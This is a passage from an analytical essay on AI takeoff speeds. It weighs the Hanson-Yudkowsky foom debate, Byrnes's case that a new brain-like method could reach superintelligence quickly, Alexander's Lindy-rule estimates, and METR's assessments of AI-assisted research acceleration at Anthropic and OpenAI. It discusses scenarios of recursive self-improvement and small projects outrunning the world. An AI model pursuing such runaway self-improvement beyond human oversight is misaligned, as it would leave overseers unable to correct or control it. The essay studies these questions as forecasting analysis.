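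The hybrids are not independent alternatives to the transformer, because they still contain attention and their designers could draw on years of experience with transformers. A rival can also match a transformer at one size and fall behind at a larger one, as the LSTM does, so a fair test has to compare the two at several levels of compute. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects how quickly performance improves with compute. Some found little effect, while a study of speech found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues did for text.

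The most likely possibility is that a limited group of designs scales well and the transformer was the first one researchers found. In that case, the field needed one of these designs, but not the transformer in particular. Training xLSTM and the transformer at increasing sizes would be a good test. If they improved at the same rate, then a network that passes a summary forward could also have led to today's AI, and the old LSTM's weakness was in the details of its design. This would be evidence against the claim that the transformer was necessary, but good designs would still be much better than bad ones.

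### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helped at first, but that general methods that make better use of growing compute eventually did better. In chess, for example, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs built on human understanding of the game. Sutton thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could use compute in this way.

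Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that the best methods in the long run are those that gain most from additional compute, though people sometimes read the essay as saying that only compute matters and methods don't. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues quantify his point. A method whose loss falls faster as compute grows will eventually reach a lower loss than its rivals, even if it starts with a higher one.

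Sutton's rule would not have led anyone to choose the transformer, though. An LSTM is also a general method that learns from data with very little built-in knowledge of language, but it used compute much less efficiently. The history of training data fits the rule only partly. Filtering that hurts performance at large scale is a good example of what Sutton warned about, but AI companies still spend billions of dollars on data, including material written by human experts.

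Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might perform worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. A million researchers with a fixed stock of chips might think of such an algorithm and reject it after a small experiment.

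## Whether a new AI method is needed, and whether it would be enough

Some researchers expect someone to discover a method so much better than LLMs that superintelligence would follow within months, with hardly any further research. People were arguing about this possibility a decade before the first LLMs.

### Deep insights or many small ones

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities.

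Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that good architecture comes from deep insights. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same parts, but only humans do science, so a small change in design could make a mind enormously more capable. A small team with the right insights might therefore build an AI system that improved itself until it was far ahead of everyone else.

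Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stop early or to accelerate too quickly for people to follow, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce a pace in between. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, is an example of self-improvement that stops early. When programmers apply it to itself, it gains a little speed once, and repeating the process adds nothing. The Jones model suggests that the range between the two outcomes is wider than Yudkowsky thought, since progress can accelerate and still take years.

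Hanson's main example was Doug Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better ones, which is the same loop on a small scale. But the team never became dramatically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key ideas are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from the many people who build and use them. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander illustrates this view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then to the railway.

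Hanson also offered another explanation for the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which was that language let people accumulate knowledge. In his account, accumulated knowledge brings little benefit until there is enough of it, and a great deal afterwards. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are. He accepted that a powerful enough insight could have the effect Yudkowsky described, but thought this unlikely.

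About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared their expectations with events.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would entering facts by hand, as the Cyc project did, lead to capable AI? | No | It looked promising | No |
| Would progress depend on huge amounts of compute? | No, a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a human-level mind | More than on new architectures | Yes |
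| Would AI projects come to share designs and improvements? | Not easily | Yes | Yes, mostly through neural networks and the transformer |
| Would AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Not much | A lot | Not to play Go, but LLMs learn from human text |

The review concludes that Hanson did a little better. Some readers disagreed, arguing for instance that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress on their existing computers if they had been given a description of the transformer.

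The transformer doesn't fit either account well. It improved efficiency more than all the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so it was a large insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected. But Google published it, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A method can therefore be very important without giving its inventors control of what follows. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* questions Yudkowsky's belief that a small organisation could beat Google to human-level AI, and events so far have supported the critics on that point.

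### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a scenario close to Yudkowsky's. His argument has four steps:

1. The human cortex shows that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists.
2. LLMs lack this algorithm, and further development will not give it to them.
3. AI based on the algorithm would need very little compute.
4. Once such AI could do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, a person-year being one person's work for a year.

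Byrnes concludes that an obscure method could lead to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He thinks this could happen even if AI systems did none of the research.

### What the cortex proves

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same algorithm, which learns from scratch. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. Yet the same design has let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to what their ancestors did on the African savannah.

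The brain proves that a physical system can do these things, but it is less clear that the algorithm is simple. One reader of the essay pointed out that the genome has room for 20 innovations, each of which might be hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it first appeared. If so, developers who rediscovered them one at a time would see gradual progress. Another reader replied that the order matters. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

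AI researchers may also have found much of the algorithm already. One commenter quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, the brain would be evidence that existing neural networks can go much further.

The history of human invention is a bigger problem for Byrnes. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and they built rockets only after a very large population had accumulated knowledge over hundreds of generations. The Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools even though they had the same kind of cortex as everyone else. The brain's learning algorithm may have been necessary for human technology, but it was far from enough without many people who could learn from one another.

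### Whether LLMs lack something essential

Byrnes says he will not argue for his claim that LLMs can't reach superintelligence, but he gives a reason for suspecting it. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge, and he thinks it is unclear how they could go much further. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but Byrnes is confident that an LLM trained on material without any grammar would not.

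LLMs learn partly by imitation, but developers also train them by rewarding them for solving problems. AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved, so they can go beyond human knowledge, at least where a computer can check the answer. Byrnes, who once said that LLMs would plateau, now expects them to keep improving in some respects, as chess engines keep improving at chess, but to remain weaker than people in others.

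Byrnes's test of general intelligence is whether an AI system could found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. An intelligence explosion requires only AI that is good at AI research, so LLMs could produce one even if Byrnes is right about what they lack.

### How much compute and research the new method would need

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI system at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², roughly a fifteenth of the calculations that one commenter estimates a human brain performs in a lifetime. Byrnes bases his guess mostly on his own opinions about how the brain works, which he doesn't defend in the essay.

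If it is correct, the shortage of chips for experiments would matter much less. The laboratory with a million artificial researchers could test new ideas at full size instead of extrapolating from small models. But it would also have many competitors. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough compute to train a superintelligence.

He does not claim that the method would be easy to find. He thinks most of the work comes before the method can do anything that LLMs can't, at a stage when few people outside a small research field have heard of it. He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond it took very little extra work.

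Byrnes contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a year. He says that scenario requires millions of person-years of research to make progress that he estimates would take 30 at most. If the work divided perfectly, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers could do 30 person-years of work in 11 days. Three million person-years would take them 3,000 years, but a million artificial researchers of equal ability could finish in three. *AI 2027* therefore depends on a large increase in research effort, which hardly matters in Byrnes's scenario once the method works.

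A commenter called Ryan doubts that the final stage would be so short. Using results from AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled human's level to well beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects progress to be even slower when AI systems start to match the best human experts. If Byrnes's guess about compute is right, this doesn't refute him, because many universities could afford 300 graphics cards. But Ryan rejects that guess too. He expects early versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, so only the owners of very large data centres could make them useful. He thinks those versions would already automate a lot of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

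Ryan also expects developers to combine the new method with LLMs and with imitation of human work, since both would make it useful sooner. Byrnes replies that imitation would hinder a brain-like system. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it instead would not help her learn. This may be true of people, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't use the vast human knowledge in LLMs and their training data.

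Even if Byrnes is right, the leap he describes would not be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, because human researchers would produce most of it. He expects AI systems to contribute only near the end and to shorten the process slightly. In that case, a new method would be enough to produce superintelligence, and the loop Good described would begin afterwards.

### Why nobody has found it yet

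One objection is that if such a powerful method were possible, someone would probably have found it by now, because thousands of people are looking for better AI methods and the rewards are enormous. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky on the speed of AI progress in 2021. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

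Most of these are poor comparisons. Few people were trying to improve suitcases, whereas AI companies employ thousands of researchers to improve learning algorithms. Physicists did work intensely on the chain reaction, but they achieved one only four years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Byrnes suggests that the missing AI method may require a similar advance in basic understanding. That is possible, but it would mean the method has not been available all along.

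His best example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. When he wrote, nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the certainty of lasting fame. He thought that billions of dollars in company funding might not have produced a proof either, and that the eventual proof could still turn out to be elegant. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the question. The example still shows that talented people can fail to find a valuable result for 167 years, but it no longer shows that a much larger research effort that included AI would also fail.

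The comparison with AI methods is imperfect. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove and could check a proof without building anything. Nobody has described the missing algorithm that exactly, and a researcher who found it would have to train a system to know that it worked.

### Whether AI systems would find the method first

LLM agents might discover the new method themselves, in which case the need for it would only delay an explosion. Byrnes replies that he expects LLMs to help researchers only as search engines and programming tools do, without becoming independent researchers. He also says his concern is what would happen after the method is found, even if LLMs find it.

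In his second reply, he concedes the point that matters for the research-effort claim, because if existing AI systems can find the missing method, a large enough increase in research effort is sufficient. The comparison with search engines also looks weaker now that AI has helped settle the problem Byrnes chose as an example of a hard one.

If he is right about compute, AI is also more likely to discover such a method. A million artificial researchers would be well suited to looking for a method that needs one graphics card, because each could test its own candidate at full size.

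But Byrnes thinks the method would do almost nothing impressive until it was nearly complete. If so, a system with 19 of 20 essential parts might perform no better than one with none. The artificial researchers would then get little sign that they were on the right path, and without such signs they would have to try an enormous number of combinations. The value of extra researchers depends heavily on whether incomplete versions of the method would be useful. Ryan and Christiano think incomplete versions would be, and the history of neural networks mostly supports this view, since attention improved translation for several years before anyone built a transformer.

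### What other researchers expect

Several well-known researchers share Byrnes's doubts about LLMs but not his scenario. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, may use deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) but will not be an LLM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Both summaries come from Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026).

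Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes a position between these critics and the leading laboratories. In November 2025 he said that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, because existing models generalise much less well than people do. He added that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

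These researchers agree that LLMs are incomplete, but they agree less about what is missing. Their claims are mostly about human-level AI, so they don't settle whether LLMs could automate enough AI research to cause an intelligence explosion, or to find what is missing.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so and nine were academics. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods. The academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

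Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student doubted that existing LLMs could produce an idea that changes the whole approach to AI, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pretraining models within one or two years. If the student is right, AI systems could improve the existing method rapidly and still fail to replace it. A professor, by contrast, described AI research as an enormous search through possible settings and designs, and saw no obstacle to automating it.

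The division between companies and universities doesn't show which group is right. Company researchers have seen unpublished results, and some recalled earlier objections that turned out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics said that their own culture rewards scepticism, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the resulting sample was small and not random. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the balance of opinion, especially since they took place before the advances of 2026.

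### Alexander's estimate

Even if AGI requires a new method, that method may not be far away. Alexander lists the main advances behind today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason before answering in 2024. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so he gives an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three.

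The 25% comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between one advance and the next. There is then a one in four chance that at least three-quarters of the gap is over. If nine years are exactly three-quarters of it, the whole gap is 12 years and three remain. More generally, if T years have passed since the last advance:

chance of another within t years = t / (T + t)

For T = 9 and t = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years.

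Checking the rule against earlier gaps between advances provides no evidence about AI in particular, because the rule passes for a gap of any length. The rule gives a 25% chance that the next advance will arrive within a third of the time that has already passed since the last one. This happens whenever the prediction is made in the last quarter of a gap, so it happens for exactly a quarter of predictions spread evenly across the gap. In the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010 on Alexander's list, the advance arrived in time for predictions made after about 1999. In the seven years before the transformer, it arrived in time for those made after early 2015.

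The result also depends on which advances count and on how one treats the gaps between them. The alternatives below use Alexander's dates.

| Assumption | Chance of a comparable advance within three years |
|---|---|
| Alexander's rule, counting from reasoning models (2024) | 60% |
| Alexander's rule, counting from the transformer (2017) | 25% |
| Alexander's rule, counting from deep learning (2010) | 16% |
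| Constant rate, with two advances since 2010 | 31% |
| Constant rate, with four advances since the mid-1950s | 16% |

The constant-rate figures assume that advances arrive at random, at the average rate for the period. The 31% is probably too high for that method, because the count starts in a year that was chosen because an advance happened then. The 16% may be too low, because AI now has far more researchers than it had for most of those 70 years. Alexander expects this growth to outweigh the increasing difficulty of new ideas, so he thinks his rule is, if anything, too slow. A figure between 15% and 30% seems reasonable, but it comes from a handful of events and could easily be wrong.

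A more serious problem is that the rule predicts some advance as important as the transformer, which may not be the one LLMs need. If only half of such advances would supply what is missing, Alexander's 25% falls to about 12%. If AGI needs two such advances, the chance of getting both within three years is lower still. Byrnes, who has more faith in a new method than almost anyone, guessed in 2025 that it would probably take 5 to 25 years and doubted that it would take less than five. One commenter on his essay put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if progress with LLMs stalls, partly because training runs that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime have become cheap.

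Alexander's broader point holds despite these criticisms. Someone who is certain that LLMs can't lead to AGI still has no good reason to be certain that AGI is decades away.

He also expects a new method to cause little disruption to the trend. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, he argues, companies will not risk replacing them. If they stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about, after which progress will resume at about the same rate. This assumes that one of the known alternatives works. If none does, finding a new one could take much longer.

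Once someone finds a method that works, progress could be faster than Alexander expects. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up. Developers would not have to repeat that step. If a new method became more valuable with scale, as the transformer did, a company could run it in an existing data centre and gain within months the kind of advantage that took years with the transformer. The company would first have to divert the data centre from running or training LLMs, which is hard to justify while LLMs are still improving.

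## What AI-assisted research at the leading labs shows

While some researchers look for a successor to LLMs, AI companies already use LLMs for much of their own research. Their records are the first direct evidence of how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide how much of it to publish.

### How much of the research AI does

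Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its LLM, Claude, performs. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of the research. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1% in March, while Patel dates the low starting point to February.

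According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by taking about 15,000 research tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task. A separate Claude model then graded AI's role on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

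One limitation of the index is that an LLM judged how much of the work LLMs were doing. A more basic limitation is that the index measures who does the work rather than how fast the research goes. If Claude makes minor experiments easy to run, researchers will run more of them, and Claude's share of the work will rise even if the important projects take as long as before.

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough limit on how much research capacity could rise if AI could do 26% of research tasks in unlimited quantity and gave no help with the rest. The limit is a 2.2-fold increase with σ at 0.61, and it runs from about 1.4-fold to 5.9-fold over the range of σ that Tadepalli considers. The real limit is probably higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks.

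Anthropic's other figures have similar weaknesses. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. But people still had to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review became the new bottleneck. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that a new model, Mythos Preview, raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news.

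People can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust staff polls. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that their output had quadrupled, progress wouldn't necessarily be four times as fast. If the duplication parameter, λ, is 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the speed of progress.

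### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also concluded that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data on training, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025.

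The results in the table use figures from *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with different choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
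| The same index, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Highest guesses in informal staff polls | 12 times |

At twice the earlier pace, two years of progress take one year. That is a large change for a company, but a far smaller one than an intelligence explosion would bring.

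METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also concluded that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. If that is right, most of the acceleration came from additional research labour, as the research-effort claim predicts. However, METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

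Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speedup below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

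### A late change of method or more research labour

Anthropic's acceleration may have come from learning to use large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year after OpenAI did, rather than from AI agents. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speedup in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models had none. Each company has therefore accelerated once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, because agents were too weak in 2024 to explain it.

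Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three, the best fit was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. All three consisted mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools.

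A larger model might also explain part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that a one-time jump alone could plausibly explain the data on public models, but not once the graph includes METR's data on unreleased models.

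If Anthropic's progress sped up because it adopted a better training method once, it should continue at about the new pace. If the main cause is research done by AI, the pace should keep rising as the models get better at research. A year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, especially when the evidence that persuaded METR is secret. The first explanation would also be a small example of the method claim, since reinforcement learning would have doubled the pace of progress without a large increase in the number of researchers.

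### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data come from an earlier stage of training. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only make use of abilities that come from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that the quality of those predictions is therefore the best guide to progress.

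OpenAI tested all the models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so *e*^(−loss) gives a typical probability for the correct token. The losses below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the probabilities assume OpenAI used natural logarithms.

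| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

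The factor of seven depends on an unusually slow period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pretraining had progressed faster before that, with the loss falling by 0.08 in roughly a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about half the recent rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI had trouble making its pretraining runs larger for about two years. Its human researchers kept finding improvements during that time, and the company kept acquiring chips. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could use the accumulated ideas and chips all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the first of the new models as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim that this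 is certainly what happened, but METR's graph can't rule it out.

The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and a model's loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Mowshowitz notes that the published figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape comes from how the measurements were made, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real. OpenAI changed its tokens well before 2026, so the change could distort the comparison with GPT-4 but is unlikely to explain the recent fall.

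### Why the loss can't separate methods from compute

Even a perfectly measured loss curve would not be enough to determine how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. That also depends on the unavoidable loss, the part that no model can eliminate, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this test set. In the small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, each tenfold increase in compute reduced the avoidable loss by about 19%. If that rate held here, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 45 times as much compute if the unavoidable loss were 0.4, and about 1,400 times as much if it were 0.6.

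Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about 140-fold in the three and a half years since GPT-4. That growth would be more than enough in the first case and far too little in the second. OpenAI could settle the question by using its current compute to train a model with its 2023 methods and data.

Such an experiment might fail, however, because old methods often break down at large scale. Patel and Han argue that newer model designs helped mainly by letting developers use more compute, because they kept training stable and avoided memory shortages. If a company can use ten times as many chips only because of a better method, dividing the gain between the method and the chips is somewhat arbitrary.

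Research labour is also hard to separate from compute once AI does part of the research, because the AI runs on chips. Patel reports that the 10% of OpenAI researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Their research effort increased, but mostly because the company let them use more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that does not rule out compute altogether.

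Pretraining loss also doesn't capture any changes made to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's falling loss curve and warned that the measure does not capture reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

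Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's staff that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. This might explain why OpenAI's loss changed direction so sharply in 2026 while broader indices of ability did not. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in the loss does not mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

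### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Pachocki thinks AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Patel, who makes the same comparison, recalls that LLMs could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, in 88 hours.

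*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by the user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a proof that adds no understanding may be worth little to them. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they will use it even if nobody can explain it. Patel thinks most progress in deep learning has come from persistence and combining known ideas, and that even the transformer could have been found earlier this way.

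Patel quotes Ord's objection that proving things is only part of mathematics. Ord sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He concedes that AI has done best at easily checked parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. He may be conceding too much about counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

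Ord's objection still holds after that correction, because people had posed every problem on the list. In AI research, "Find a way to reach this loss with less compute" is a well-posed question, and the mathematics results are good evidence that many artificial researchers could make progress on it. "Find something better than an LLM" is much vaguer, since nobody knows in advance what test an incomplete new method should pass. The mathematics results are therefore stronger evidence that AI could rapidly improve existing methods than that it could discover a new one.

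Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the one the human researcher chose, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project to start.

Checking an idea also costs more in AI research than in mathematics, because it usually means training a model. This may be why progress in the two fields has differed so much. In mathematics, 32 problems in six months is 16 times the previous yearly record, whereas Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, even though AI companies have their best models before anyone else. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

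Patel could reply that AI research is only lagging behind mathematics. METR finished its review in October, and better research takes months to produce a better model because of the generation time. Patel expects AI systems to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. If he is right, the speedup at the leading companies should soon rise well above twofold.

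OpenAI associates its breakthroughs in mathematics with a model whose loss had reached about 0.76. The company could have run many copies of its earlier models, but those models had not produced comparable results. This fits Tadepalli's view that more copies cannot make up for a missing ability. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have changed the later stages of training and let the newer model work longer on each problem.

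### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. METR's later findings allow a rough check of his estimate.

Suppose each unit of AI progress helps researchers enough to produce another *s* units. Those produce *s*² more, and so on, for a total of:

1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + … = 1/(1 − *s*)

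The total is finite if *s* is below 1, and the loop sustains itself only if *s* is at least 1. If Naam's estimate means that *s* is between 0.1 and 0.2, feedback adds between 11% and 25% to the progress that people and new chips would have produced without it.

In this simple model, *s* is also the share of current progress that comes from feedback. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as in METR's figures, AI contributes 0.8 times the original pace and the total is 2 times, so *s* is 0.8/2 = 0.4.

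| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Share of progress due to AI (*s*) | How many times too weak the loop is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 2 times | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 0.53 | 1.9 |

On METR's central estimate, the loop was still too weak in October, but by less than Naam thought. His estimate is still possible at the low end of METR's range. It would also be about right if most of Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting reinforcement learning late.

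A purely software loop could be weaker than the table suggests, because the companies were also giving their AI agents more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they could not have increased their use of agents nearly as fast. The table could also understate the loop's strength, because feedback takes time and the newest models had probably not had their full effect by October.

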